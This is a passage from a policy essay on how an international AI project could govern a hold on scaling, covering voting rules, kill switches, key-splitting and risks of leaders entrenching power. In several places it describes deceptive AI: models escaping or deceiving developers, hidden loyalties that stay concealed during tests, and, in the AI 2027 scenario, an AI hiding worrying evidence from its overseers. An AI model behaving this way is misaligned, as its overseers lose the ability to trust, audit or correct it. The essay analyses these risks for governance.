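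By then much of the danger might already have arisen, because a model could escape or deceive its developers during training or internal testing. The treaty also doesn't say whether "deploy" covers internal deployment. If it covers only public release, the project could train a stronger model and use it to automate its own research without a major decision.

Under the treaty, the other members have at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could never order a hold without the United States. The United States can also end a hold on its own.

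One clause could correct this. It requires the project to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules about what it must do before building more capable models, and requires members to adopt the policy by a two-thirds vote. Members could write checkpoints into the policy and require the same majority to pass each one. But the United States could block any policy it disliked, since that takes only a little over a third of the votes. The treaty should therefore also forbid large training runs until a policy is in force. Otherwise, a deadlock could leave the project with no checkpoints.

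Members may also train large models outside the project, using up to 10^27 operations, if the project approves and inspectors verify that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. These approvals are not on the list of major decisions either, so the American majority could grant one to an American company. Enforcing the treaty is on the list, so the United States could block any attempt to punish it for a breach.

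Drafters could fix much of this with two sentences. The first would make resumption a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The second would let any three founders start a hold of, say, 60 days, with a limit on how often the same three could do so.

### Vetoes built into the machines

Better voting rules would not help if the United States ignored the result. MacAskill therefore adds physical ways for allies to stop the project, in case the American government seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI.

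Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill doesn't say whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, and each founder had a 2 percent chance a year of using it by mistake or to win an unrelated quarrel, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 17 percent a year and 60 percent over a five-year hold. Each shutdown would also stop the safety research that the hold was meant to make time for. Requiring two founders to act together would make mistakes much rarer.

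In the newsletter edition, Forethought acknowledges that the United States might not accept shared switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if others broke the agreement. This would be a weaker check, because the United States would still have its own half of the chips if the allies destroyed theirs. If Kokotajlo's guess that tenfold computing power triples the speed of AI research also holds for smaller changes, losing half the chips would slow research by only about 28 percent. The loss might deter an American government that wanted to keep the alliance's computers, but it would not stop one determined to continue.

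The project could also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that nobody could use the weights until two thirds of the founders combined their pieces. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method in cryptography. With nine founders, the threshold would be six. The key is the point where a polynomial curve of degree five crosses the vertical axis, and each founder knows a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve, just as two points determine a straight line, and so reveal the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders would learn nothing about it. Any four founders could therefore block use of the model by withholding their pieces.

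A divided key keeps the model locked until enough founders act, whereas a data centre with a kill switch keeps running until somebody stops it. The locked model is the safer default for a hold on scaling.

A divided key protects a model's weights only until the founders first unlock them. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls that computer might be able to copy them. The project would need hardware that could use the weights without revealing them to its operators, and allied inspectors would have to be able to check that hardware. Even then, the key would not stop the United States from training a new model from scratch, so allies would also need some control over the chips to enforce a hold on training.

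The lock could also interfere with a hold. Researchers need to use existing models every day, and six governments could not approve every session. Founders could give standing permission for the models already in use and keep a separate key for each new one. They would also need backups, because if four founders lost their pieces of a key in a war or a cyberattack, nobody could ever use that model again.

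### Intelsat's voting rules

MacAskill borrows much of his design from Intelsat, which allied governments founded in 1964. The United States had a large technical lead and could have built a satellite system alone. It chose to work with other countries because it wanted a quick success in its space race with the Soviet Union, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T. Other countries would also have to build or permit ground stations.

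Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the satellite system. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) originally gave the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Later members could take no more than 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally as they joined. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6 percent.

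The United States could carry ordinary votes alone, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, satellite launches and the type of satellite, also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Britain and France together could supply those points. The American vote was still necessary, because the other members together had only 39 percent.

The European members could at first block these decisions by voting together, because the United States needed 12.5 points of support from other members, and the only other allies, Canada, Australia and Japan, had 8.5 between them. But if members had not agreed on certain urgent matters, such as a satellite launch, after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries alone.

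That compromise was reasonable for satellites, because a long deadlock would mostly have wasted time and money. If a consortium applied it to AI scaling, opponents of an unsafe training run could delay the run for only two months before the threshold fell. Members who wanted to resume would also have less reason to answer objections if they could wait for the threshold to fall.

Intelsat's permanent rules took effect in February 1973 and reduced American power. In the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, no member of the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The board could approve a substantive decision in either of two ways:

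- at least four members with two thirds of the votes could agree;
- all the members except three could agree, however few votes they had.

The United States could block the first route alone if it had the full 40 percent. But on a board of twenty, the intended size, seventeen other members could overrule it by the second route. To be sure of stopping a decision, it needed the support of three others, whereas before 1973 it had needed none.

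A consortium could use the second route to start a hold that the leading member opposed. Using that route to end a hold would be more dangerous, because it could force scaling to resume when the country with most of the computers and expertise thought that unsafe.

American negotiators accepted these later losses in return for speed and control at the start. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so Europe was willing to wait for better terms. In an AI project, the lead could grow instead, as each generation of models helped build the next. The leading state would then have less reason to give up power on schedule.

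MacAskill's treaty uses the same two stages. Members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If a five-year hold began when the project reached AGI, that deadline would fall as members were deciding whether to resume scaling. A country unhappy with the proposed arrangements could then trade its vote on resuming for better terms. The treaty should set an earlier deadline, or keep the old rules on scaling in force until members agree on new ones.

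Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that several governments can share control of an important technology. The network did succeed, reaching global coverage in 1969, five years after the first agreement, and most votes during the interim period were unanimous. But the United States never had to show whether it would obey a vote on something vital to its security, since armed forces had their own satellites for secret communications. Under the interim agreement, any member could leave on three months' notice. MacAskill's draft doesn't mention withdrawal, and if the United States left, half of the project's computers would still be on American soil.

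### Britain's say over the atomic bomb

Britain once had a formal veto over American use of atomic weapons. In the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use them against others "without each other's consent". They also set up the Combined Policy Committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, to agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.

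Britain used this right in the summer of 1945. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009), Churchill and the minister in charge of the British atomic project briefly discussed the proper form of consent but had little difficulty giving it. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that on 4 July the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The first test of an atomic bomb took place twelve days later. Nobody can know what the United States would have done if Britain had refused.

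The consent right lasted less than four and a half years. After the war, senators who learned of the clause were alarmed that another country could stop the United States from using its own weapon. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a meeting in November 1947 at which the State Department planned to end the consent right and obtain most of Britain's uranium. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that if the plan failed he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain, which was then badly short of money.

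Britain had some leverage of its own. Arneson explained in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the two countries had been splitting new uranium ore equally since 1946. Britain was accumulating far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. But British leaders badly wanted technical information for their own atomic programme, and the United States had largely stopped supplying it.

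On 7 January 1948, Britain, the United States and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain gave up its veto, and the United States later obtained most of the available uranium ore. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, though they shared less than Britain had hoped.

In December 1950, during the Korean War, Prime Minister Clement Attlee went to Washington after Truman seemed to suggest at a press conference that he might use the atomic bomb. According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Truman promised not to consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put the promise in writing. American officials later argued that he had corrected himself, and asked the British to remove the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. *Great Britain, the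 United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) recounts that British governments kept seeking a formal agreement on consultation over the next few years, while the Americans insisted on deciding alone.

The Quebec Agreement was easier to discard than a modern treaty might be, because Roosevelt had signed it in secret during a war and the Senate had never approved it. Even if the Senate approved an AI treaty, Congress could undermine it by refusing money or by restricting what the project told its allies, as it restricted atomic information in 1946. Britain also had no physical means of enforcing its veto. If Britain had held part of the key to each bomb, the United States would have had to bargain harder, but it could have built new bombs without British locks.

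### Lifting a worldwide halt

Some proposals would restrict AI development everywhere, not only among allies. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of everyone's training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. These restrictions would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

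The two plans divide the power to lift restrictions differently. MAGIC's members could decide whether to let the consortium train a stronger model separately from whether to let companies resume scaling. They might find the first decision too easy, since they would all share the benefits and no outsider could compete with them. Under the institute's plan, no privileged developer could scale while others waited. Any relaxation would also apply to rivals, so each government would have to consider what the others might do with the same permission.

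Neither plan can rely on formal votes alone, because member states would enforce the restrictions on their own territory. If China stopped enforcing them, the United States would probably do the same without waiting for a council vote. In practice, either country could end the halt by itself, but a gradual and orderly resumption would need the consent of both. The MAGIC proposal expressly leaves out the detailed rules for enforcing a moratorium, so it offers little guidance on how to get that consent.

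### The dispute over *AI 2040*

Critics raised the same problem with Plan A soon after its publication in July 2026. Plan A explains in detail how the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres, and it gives each country the means to destroy the other's AI chips, though a country that did so would lose its own. But in one dispute over a training method, the two leaders simply "bargain and threaten" until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The AI Futures Project describes the general result as a ban on practices that most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

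One critic objected that this is hardly a decision procedure. Countries usually sign agreements so they can settle disputes by known rules, as members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to do, instead of by testing who is stronger. Plan A asks the United States and China to let each other cripple a growing part of their economies, but does not say how they would resolve a disagreement before either did so. The critic also doubted that powerful states would reach wise decisions merely because they were well informed.

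Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose and had deliberately left room for governments to handle disputes case by case. He invited the critic to suggest a better international structure and said the team might work on one later. He argued that even without one, openness about research and the mutual threat to destroy chips would be much better than the present situation.

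The critic answered that the missing rules would make governments less likely to join. A leader might destroy the other side's chips to gain an economic advantage, or because of an unrelated crisis. The trigger would also be less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning that an AI project has become dangerous might come from a divided panel of experts.

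Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the gap hides a conflict of interest between the United States and China. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, terms that Washington is likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to China like an attempt to contain it.

The critics have the stronger case on resumption, because somebody has to end the scenario's final hold, though Kokotajlo is right that a deal without voting rules could still be better than an uncontrolled race. "Bargaining clout" is also impossible to count. If the United States had 40 percent of it, China 35 and everyone else 25, the United States could outvote China with support from countries holding less than half of that 25 percent. China would therefore have good reason to dispute the percentages.

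Earlier in the scenario, the two countries jointly raise a ceiling on capability. A simpler rule for the final hold would keep that ceiling in place until both agreed to raise it. Neither country would have to measure the other's influence or fear being outvoted, but either could prolong the hold for its own reasons.

Giving allied states a role would be harder. If their votes could break a tie between the two powers, China would probably refuse to join, since the United States has many more allies that are rich and technically advanced. Allied states could instead have the right to see the evidence and to delay resuming scaling for a fixed period, which would give them time to object without letting them decide the outcome.

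## How leaders could use a hold to entrench themselves

Leaders entrench themselves when they use temporary authority to make their own power hard to remove. People who control a hold on scaling may want to keep it for reasons unrelated to safety. Voting rules restrain them only while they need other people's cooperation, and a long hold could reduce that need. Hastings-Woodhouse says a project should have detailed plans for emergencies including an internal power grab, the theft of its models, and threats of military action.

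### From safety measure to monopoly

Suppose a government merges its AI companies and then stops scaling because the next model might escape control. It bans everyone else from training such a model so that a less careful developer can't overtake the project. The ban also removes the competitors who might have sold equally good models to the government's opponents.

During a hold, the project keeps its strongest models to itself because criminals might misuse them and foreign rivals might copy them. Insiders keep using them, and their advantage over outsiders can grow even if no model becomes more capable. If the number of expert-level AIs doubled once or twice a year, as in the mid-2030s pause in *AI 2040*, a five-year hold would end with 32 to about 1,000 times as many. In a consolidated project, one organisation would control all of them.

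Officials also have good reasons for secrecy, at least about the models' weights and the project's defences. They can give the same reasons for hiding how they use the models or what the assessors think of the risk.

A hold also has no natural end point, such as a surrender in a war, because nobody can say when superintelligence will become safe to build. A leader can always say truthfully that some doubt remains, and outsiders who have not seen the evidence cannot easily challenge this. Since each of these steps has a respectable purpose, leaders could take all of them in good faith and only later notice how much power they had gained.

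### Four kinds of abuse

The easiest abuse is to prolong the hold in order to keep the monopoly. If the hold continues by default, a leader can do this while appearing cautious to outsiders, simply by leaving the safety researchers short of computers or raising the standard of proof whenever they come close to meeting it.

Leaders can also use the project's models for political advantage without breaking the hold, since it covers only scaling. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, 2025) lists some likely requests. Lawyers would ask for help defeating lawsuits, the communications team for help beating the project's critics, and the security team for help identifying employees who might be leaking. Everyone with access would ask for advice on anything from office politics to national politics. Most of these tasks are ordinary, but if one side's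 lawyers and strategists had thousands of expert AIs and the other side had only old public models, courts and elections would no longer be fair.

A faction inside the project might instead resume scaling in secret. Each month of secret work would add a full month to its lead, because no one else would be training new models during the hold. It would gain little by doing this in a race, when its rivals would be training new models too. The secret experiments at Los Alamos during the nuclear test moratorium are a partial precedent, though they had the president's approval and served no faction.

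Finally, leaders could dismiss people who object, claiming that those people had broken security rules or endangered the project. This would make the other abuses easier to hide. Suppose 500 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year is about 99 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Dismissing the people most likely to talk would lower it further.

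### AI systems instead of accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people might seize control of a state. In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Once AI systems can do their jobs, a leader may no longer need them. The report describes three routes to power, and a hold affects each one differently.

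One risk is singular loyalty, in which heads of government or military commanders replace their staff with AI systems that obey them alone. A hold does not prevent this, because models at the level of human experts could already fill many government posts. Consolidation makes it easier, since the state has only one supplier and cannot compare that supplier's models with a competitor's.

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if a project's leaders have secretly trained it to serve them and to behave normally, including in tests, until they need it. A long hold gives auditors more time to find such loyalties, but few people outside the project would have the skill or access to look for them. The models would also be doing the alignment research that resumption depends on, and could build the same loyalty into their successors.

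The third route is exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. A hold guarantees exclusive access if the project releases nothing comparable, but it also limits the abilities insiders can use. If the hold keeps AI at the level of top human experts, a leader would command an enormous staff of experts but no strategist better than every human. This limit protects outsiders as long as everyone respects it, so secretly resuming scaling is the most dangerous of the four abuses.

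A leader who attempted a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI, because the leader would have to switch off many of the project's controls. If the models were misaligned, they might keep the power they seized for themselves.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the most detailed story of a slowdown leading to this kind of power. In it, researchers at a fictional American company called OpenBrain find signs that its best model is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. In one of the two endings, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and the company would have carried on if two members had voted the other way.

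OpenBrain loses its lead over China because of the slowdown. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The heads of the five companies could have fought this in court, but they cooperate in return for places in the merged project. The committee thus absorbs the people best placed to resist it, growing to 5–10 executives and 5–10 officials, including the president.

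*AI 2027* describes some members who daydream about taking over the world and others who fear that a colleague will. They might justify taking power to themselves as a way to prevent a dictatorship. An executive thinks he must act before the president makes the AIs loyal to himself. The president thinks that because nobody elected the executive, he should assert democratic authority now and work out the details later.

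The committee therefore requires all its members to approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals. The AIs must rank the committee's formal orders above those of any single leader, and each member can read the records of the others' conversations with the AIs. These checks are sensible, but they mostly protect the members from one another. People outside the committee cannot read the records or vote on the AIs' goals.

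By March of the 2028 election year, the project's model could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some committee members think the government should be able to ask it which policies people want, and others answer that rival candidates could make the same argument. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because somebody might expose a less fair decision. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI, the vice president replies that Congress is too slow. He wins, and the election is mostly fair, but only because a small group privately decided that it should be.

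The story leaves open whether the committee later gives up its power. Members who did something illegal while rising to power might fear that investigators with superhuman AI would find out. But if the committee splits, some members might go to Congress or the press, and the AIs would not all serve one side. The outcome would probably be decided in 2028, before most people noticed the struggle, so safeguards introduced after that would be too late.

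*AI 2027* is better evidence about consolidation than about long holds. Its slowdown lasts only a few months, and by February 2028 the president has chosen to race China. The story was also a forecast rather than a recommendation, and Kokotajlo told the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that even this more hopeful ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

### Why secrecy matters so much

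In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo explains how such a small group could end up in charge without planning to. He expects the leaders of any project that builds AGI to hide it for as long as they can, because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

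The leaders would have a strong reason to tell the president about the project. If he first heard about it from a whistleblower, he might close it, but if he already knew, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. He could not judge the safety case himself, and each outside expert he consulted might leak. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing funding but failed to hide it from Soviet spies, so Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

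Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now expects even good people to be tempted to keep power. For instance, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and ask their AIs how to avoid it.

India's emergency of 1975 is an example of a similar motive without AI. That June, a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. Within two weeks, the president declared a national emergency on her advice. The government jailed opponents and censored the press, and parliament postponed the election due in 1976. Gandhi finally called an election in early 1977 and lost. Historians disagree about why she took the risk, but censorship may have hidden her unpopularity from her as well as from the public. A leader whose AI could forecast the vote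 accurately might never have called the election.

Kokotajlo is not confident in his view, and accepts that openness would give dangerous people some information sooner. He thinks this would do little harm because rivals will race as hard as they can anyway. That reason is weaker during a hold that rivals respect, since a published discovery could help one of them cheat. On the other hand, he guessed in 2025 that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it, and a hold could let leaders keep a capability secret for years.

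### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson concluded that it was very unclear whether concentrating development in one organisation is wise. Their best guess was that it is "probably net bad" because of the concentration of power.

A merger would give one project more resources than any single company and remove restraints. Competing companies have the expertise to notice a rival's hidden loyalties and a reason to expose them. They also have to sell good models to the public, while a monopoly can keep its best models to itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving the two less able to check each other. Lawmakers could require the project to share its models and accept oversight. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government can reverse these policy choices,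 whereas a company with competitors has to sell its models to survive.

They found the supposed benefits of merging uncertain. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might slow that race too, and competition sometimes makes companies safer. Pooling computers might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might centralise its own projects in response, or try harder to steal American models. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop scaling. The merger might therefore make a hold less likely, as well as easier to abuse.

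Hadshar and Davidson list many ways they could be wrong. For example, only a single project might be secure enough against theft, or governments might fail to regulate several companies. Their conclusion also depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in the field would put it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that with several projects there is a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a 5 percent chance of permanent dictatorship if no takeover happens. Suppose also that merging the projects doubles that 5 percent to 10. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of takeover to below 5 percent. But if the risk of takeover starts at 40 percent, the merger only has to cut it to just under 37 percent. So people who agree about how dangerous concentrated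 power is can still disagree about whether to merge, because they estimate the risk of takeover differently.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They would rather improve both arrangements than push for either one.

### Power without a hold

A race can also concentrate power. If one company's AI improved itself fast enough, the company could become more powerful than everyone who might restrain it, and its chief executive might have fewer formal checks than a president. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to continue. A misaligned AI then learns which evidence would worry the members and hides it from them. All the humans lose control, including the leaders who expected to benefit.

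Hadshar and Davidson note that racing makes coups more likely, because safeguards against coups take time and money. A five-year hold would give a legislature time to pass laws on how officials may use AI, and give auditors time to learn to find hidden loyalties in AI systems. But if the leaders use those years to entrench themselves, the delay helps them more than it helps the public, so it matters a great deal which safeguards are in place when the hold begins.

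A coalition of states may offer some protection. MacAskill argues in a note for Forethought that if several governments have meaningful control over a project and one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. He thinks a single project might become a de facto world government if AI improved very quickly, so he considers it very important to avoid one-man rule. The other governments can resist only if their votes count and they control some of the machines. They might also prefer to share the monopoly, as the company heads in *AI 2027* do.

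### The near-copy objection

One critic in the online debate about *AI 2040* argued that no safeguard of this kind is reliable. For every plan that avoids both an AI disaster and a concentration of power, the critic said, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the people running it take power. Anyone able to carry out the first plan could carry out the second, and would be better off doing so. For example, Plan A would stop AI companies from keeping records of some users' conversations. The United States and China could sign the deal without that protection, since neither needs it to restrain the other. The critic thought only Plan S, the indefinite halt, avoided the problem.

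Kokotajlo agreed that AGI tends to concentrate power, but replied that concentration comes in degrees. A consortium of several governments would be far less bad than one global dictator, especially if public knowledge of how companies trained their AIs helped some of those governments remain democracies. A calculation in MacAskill's note supports this. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going on to include all 8 billion multiplies it by only another 80. The calculation assumes that the governments represent their citizens, and entrenched leaders would undermine that representation.

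Leaders can remove any safeguard that outsiders cannot enforce, as the objection says, but it wrongly assumes that the people who run a plan all share one interest. A coup that benefits the group may ruin some of its members, who can expect a purge afterwards and may prefer to expose it. Similarly, armies in most countries could seize power, but in most years they don't. Plan S could also be abused, since the governments enforcing a worldwide ban could secretly exempt a project of their own. The objection therefore doesn't favor Plan S over the others, but it is a good reason to ask what leaders would risk or lose by abusing each plan.

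### What would count as evidence

Nobody has observed leaders using a hold on AI scaling to entrench themselves, so the case that they could do so is based on arguments, a fictional scenario and historical analogies. These can show that entrenchment is possible, but not how likely it is.

Events in 2026 give little evidence either way. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated voluntarily giving the government shares in the company. In the same week, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A company can want a pause for honest reasons. But a government that owned part of a company would profit from a hold that kept competitors out, so the two measures together would deserve more suspicion than either alone.

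If a hold began, each kind of abuse would resemble something innocent. Some observations would help to tell them apart:

| What outsiders see | Innocent explanation | Sign of entrenchment | Sign against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hold keeps being extended | The research is not finished | Leaders widen their own use of models they call too dangerous for others | Leaders restrict their own use as well |
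| Officials rely on internal models | The models improve public services | Campaign staff have access and opponents do not | Opponents get the same access and can check the records |
| The project uses more computing power | It is doing more safety research | Inspectors cannot see what the computers are doing | Inspectors can account for the computing power |
| Critics lose their jobs | They broke security rules | The project dismisses critics but excuses the same breach by others | An independent body reviews the evidence and agrees |

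Some evidence about this risk could arrive before any hold. If companies' internal models pulled further ahead of their public ones, exclusive access would become a more serious danger. Researchers could also plant hidden loyalties in test models and ask independent auditors to find them. If the auditors repeatedly failed, the case against giving one project a monopoly would be stronger. Reliable success would weaken that case, but only if auditors would have the same access to the real models.

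## Limits that keep a hold from becoming permanent power

A hold that continues until there is agreement to end it guards against resuming too early, but it also lets the people inside the project keep exclusive access to their models for as long as a deadlock lasts. Having the hold expire unless it is renewed removes that advantage but risks letting unsafe scaling resume.

A statute could ease this conflict by setting different defaults for the ban on scaling and the powers that come with it. The ban would last until the board and the legislature lifted it, but exclusive access, secrecy and emergency powers would end on fixed dates unless the legislature renewed them.

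| Part of the hold | If nobody votes | Main cost of that default |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training stronger models | Continues | The ban may outlast the reasons for it |
| Protection of the models' weights | Continues | Officials may hide other things behind it |
| Use of the models for anything except safety research | Ends | Public services lose a useful tool |
| Secrecy about uses, test results and risk estimates | Ends | Rivals may learn something |
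| Emergency powers over companies and staff | End | Officials must ask again if a new threat appears |

Leaders who blocked every vote would keep the ban in place but lose most of their privileges. Someone who wanted a longer hold purely for safety would lose very little.

### Where the ban and the powers overlap

Enforcing the ban means inspecting data centres and sometimes seizing computers. If those powers expired, companies could ignore the ban. The legislature should therefore put inspection into permanent law, with ordinary warrants and appeals, rather than into the emergency powers.

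Protection of the weights cannot expire either, because anyone who obtained them could go on training the model in secret.

Exclusive access is harder to deal with because the project can end it either by letting outsiders in or by no longer using the models itself. Stopping all use would also stop the safety research and prolong the hold. The statute should say that when exclusive access lapses, safety research continues with outside researchers admitted, and other internal uses stop.

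Rules on access would also have to replace the pressure of competitors, which a consolidated project does not have.

### One body declares, another governs

Constitutions have the same difficulty with emergencies. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, describes an "exit problem" in which the rules set out who may declare an emergency and how, but don't adequately specify how it ends, so governments can renew it indefinitely.

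France's constitution lets the president decide whether a grave crisis exists and how long to keep special powers. Charles de Gaulle used them in April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

The Roman Republic split these choices. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, its two annually elected chief executives, to appoint a dictator with wide military and police powers. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and could serve for at most six months, with no renewal. The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman, who drew on Rome for his own design for emergency powers, counted about ninety dictators over three centuries, none of whom stayed past the limit.

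The rule failed once generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the title without a time limit after winning a civil war in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

An AI project could copy the Roman division by letting the board declare a hold and giving a separate custodian control over internal use of the models. No board member or president could serve as custodian. With six-month terms, a five-year hold would need ten custodians, each of whom would leave soon after learning the job. Two-year terms would need only three, but each would have longer to build a following. A custodian who had secretly trained the models to be personally loyal would keep control of them after leaving office, as Sulla kept his soldiers' loyalty, so auditors should examine the models before each handover.

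### Ackerman's rising majorities

A legislature can also let the same people stay in charge but make each renewal harder. A renewal requirement alone is a weak limit. Israel's parliament, for example, can extend a state of emergency by simple majority for up to a year at a time, and when Ackerman wrote in 2004, the country had been under one since its founding in 1948.

Ackerman proposed his alternative for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or two if it was not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 percent, the following two 70 percent, and every two-month period after that 80 percent. He expected a president to use the powers more gently from the start because the rising threshold would soon make the opposition's votes necessary.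 He also wanted to make it easy for legislators to change sides, since someone who had supported the emergency twice could oppose it the third time without looking weak.

Suppose a president stops scaling on 1 March 2028 and takes emergency powers over the project's models and staff. The hold lasts 18 months, until 1 September 2029. Suppose also that Congress is in session, every member votes, and each approval needs a simple majority in both chambers and lasts two months.

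| Deadline for the vote | Senate votes needed | House votes needed | Powers then last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2028 | 51 | 218 | 8 May 2028 |
| 8 May 2028 | 60 | 261 | 8 July 2028 |
| 8 July 2028 | 70 | 305 | 8 September 2028 |
| 8 September 2028, then every two months | 80 | 348 | Two months after each vote |

The president has to win nine votes to keep the powers for the whole hold, and six of those votes require 80 percent support. If each of those six had a 90 percent chance of passing, the president would win them all only about half the time.

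If 75 percent of each chamber supports the president throughout, the powers last until 8 September 2028, two months before the presidential election. The president therefore cannot campaign as the only person able to manage the emergency, or use the powers against opponents in the last weeks of the campaign. Under the split default, the ban on scaling continues for almost a year after the powers end.

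The outcome would be much worse if the rising majorities also applied to the ban. Scaling would resume in September 2028 because 25 senators wanted it, although 75 thought it too dangerous. Ackerman's rule assumes that ending an emergency early does limited harm. He argued that terrorists could kill huge numbers of people but could not replace the government of an established democracy, so the greater long-term danger was a state with too much power. People who want a hold on scaling think AI could end human control altogether. His reasoning therefore supports a time limit on the leaders' powers but not on the ban.

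Leaders could also try to restart the time limit by declaring a new emergency over the same danger. *States of Emergency, Simultaneous Overreach and Underreach and the COVID-19 Pan(dem)ic* (Steuer, 2023) examines how governments repeatedly declared emergencies over the same crisis. In the example, the president could let the powers lapse on 8 September, declare a new emergency on 9 September and again need only 51 senators. The law should count all declarations about the same danger as one emergency, and let a court decide whether a danger is new.

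### What Ackerman's critics said

Two other constitutional lawyers, Tribe and Gudridge, argued in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) that the proposal was at most an interesting thought experiment. They complained that Ackerman left the powers vague. He mostly wrote about detaining suspects, but at times seemed to allow an open-ended list of other measures, and did not settle who would choose them or when.

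An AI statute could easily repeat that mistake. A time limit doesn't protect people from powers that can do their damage before it expires. If the statute gave a president "all necessary powers over frontier AI" for two months, that might be enough time to train a loyal model.

Tribe and Gudridge also objected to treating an emergency as a period outside ordinary constitutional law that people could later put behind them. They thought courts learn from having to justify or condemn what a government did in a crisis. This is a good argument for an AI project to keep full records after the powers expire and for letting courts rule on past abuses.

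A statute that sets an 80 percent threshold for votes in Congress raises constitutional questions. Even if courts accepted the rule, a later Congress could repeal it by ordinary legislation. A president with a majority in both chambers could have it repealed just before it applied, unless the Senate minority blocked the repeal. The rule would be much stronger in a constitution, or in a treaty that other countries could enforce.

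Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected on moral grounds to Ackerman's proposal to let officials detain people without the usual evidence, partly to reassure a frightened public. Cole argued that this uses innocent people as a means to a doubtful public relations end, and that detaining people without suspicion should reassure nobody. The objection has less force against a hold on scaling, which doesn't require mass detention. It would still apply to a project that searched employees' homes or read journalists' messages to look vigilant, and no majority, however large, would make that acceptable.

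Ackerman also anticipated that officials might use a ready-made emergency procedure for crises that ordinary law could handle. He thought the risk was worth taking because he expected attacks to be too frequent for courts to manage alone. In an AI project, people would be less tempted to declare a hold unnecessarily if doing so gave them no new powers.

### How emergency constitutions have worked

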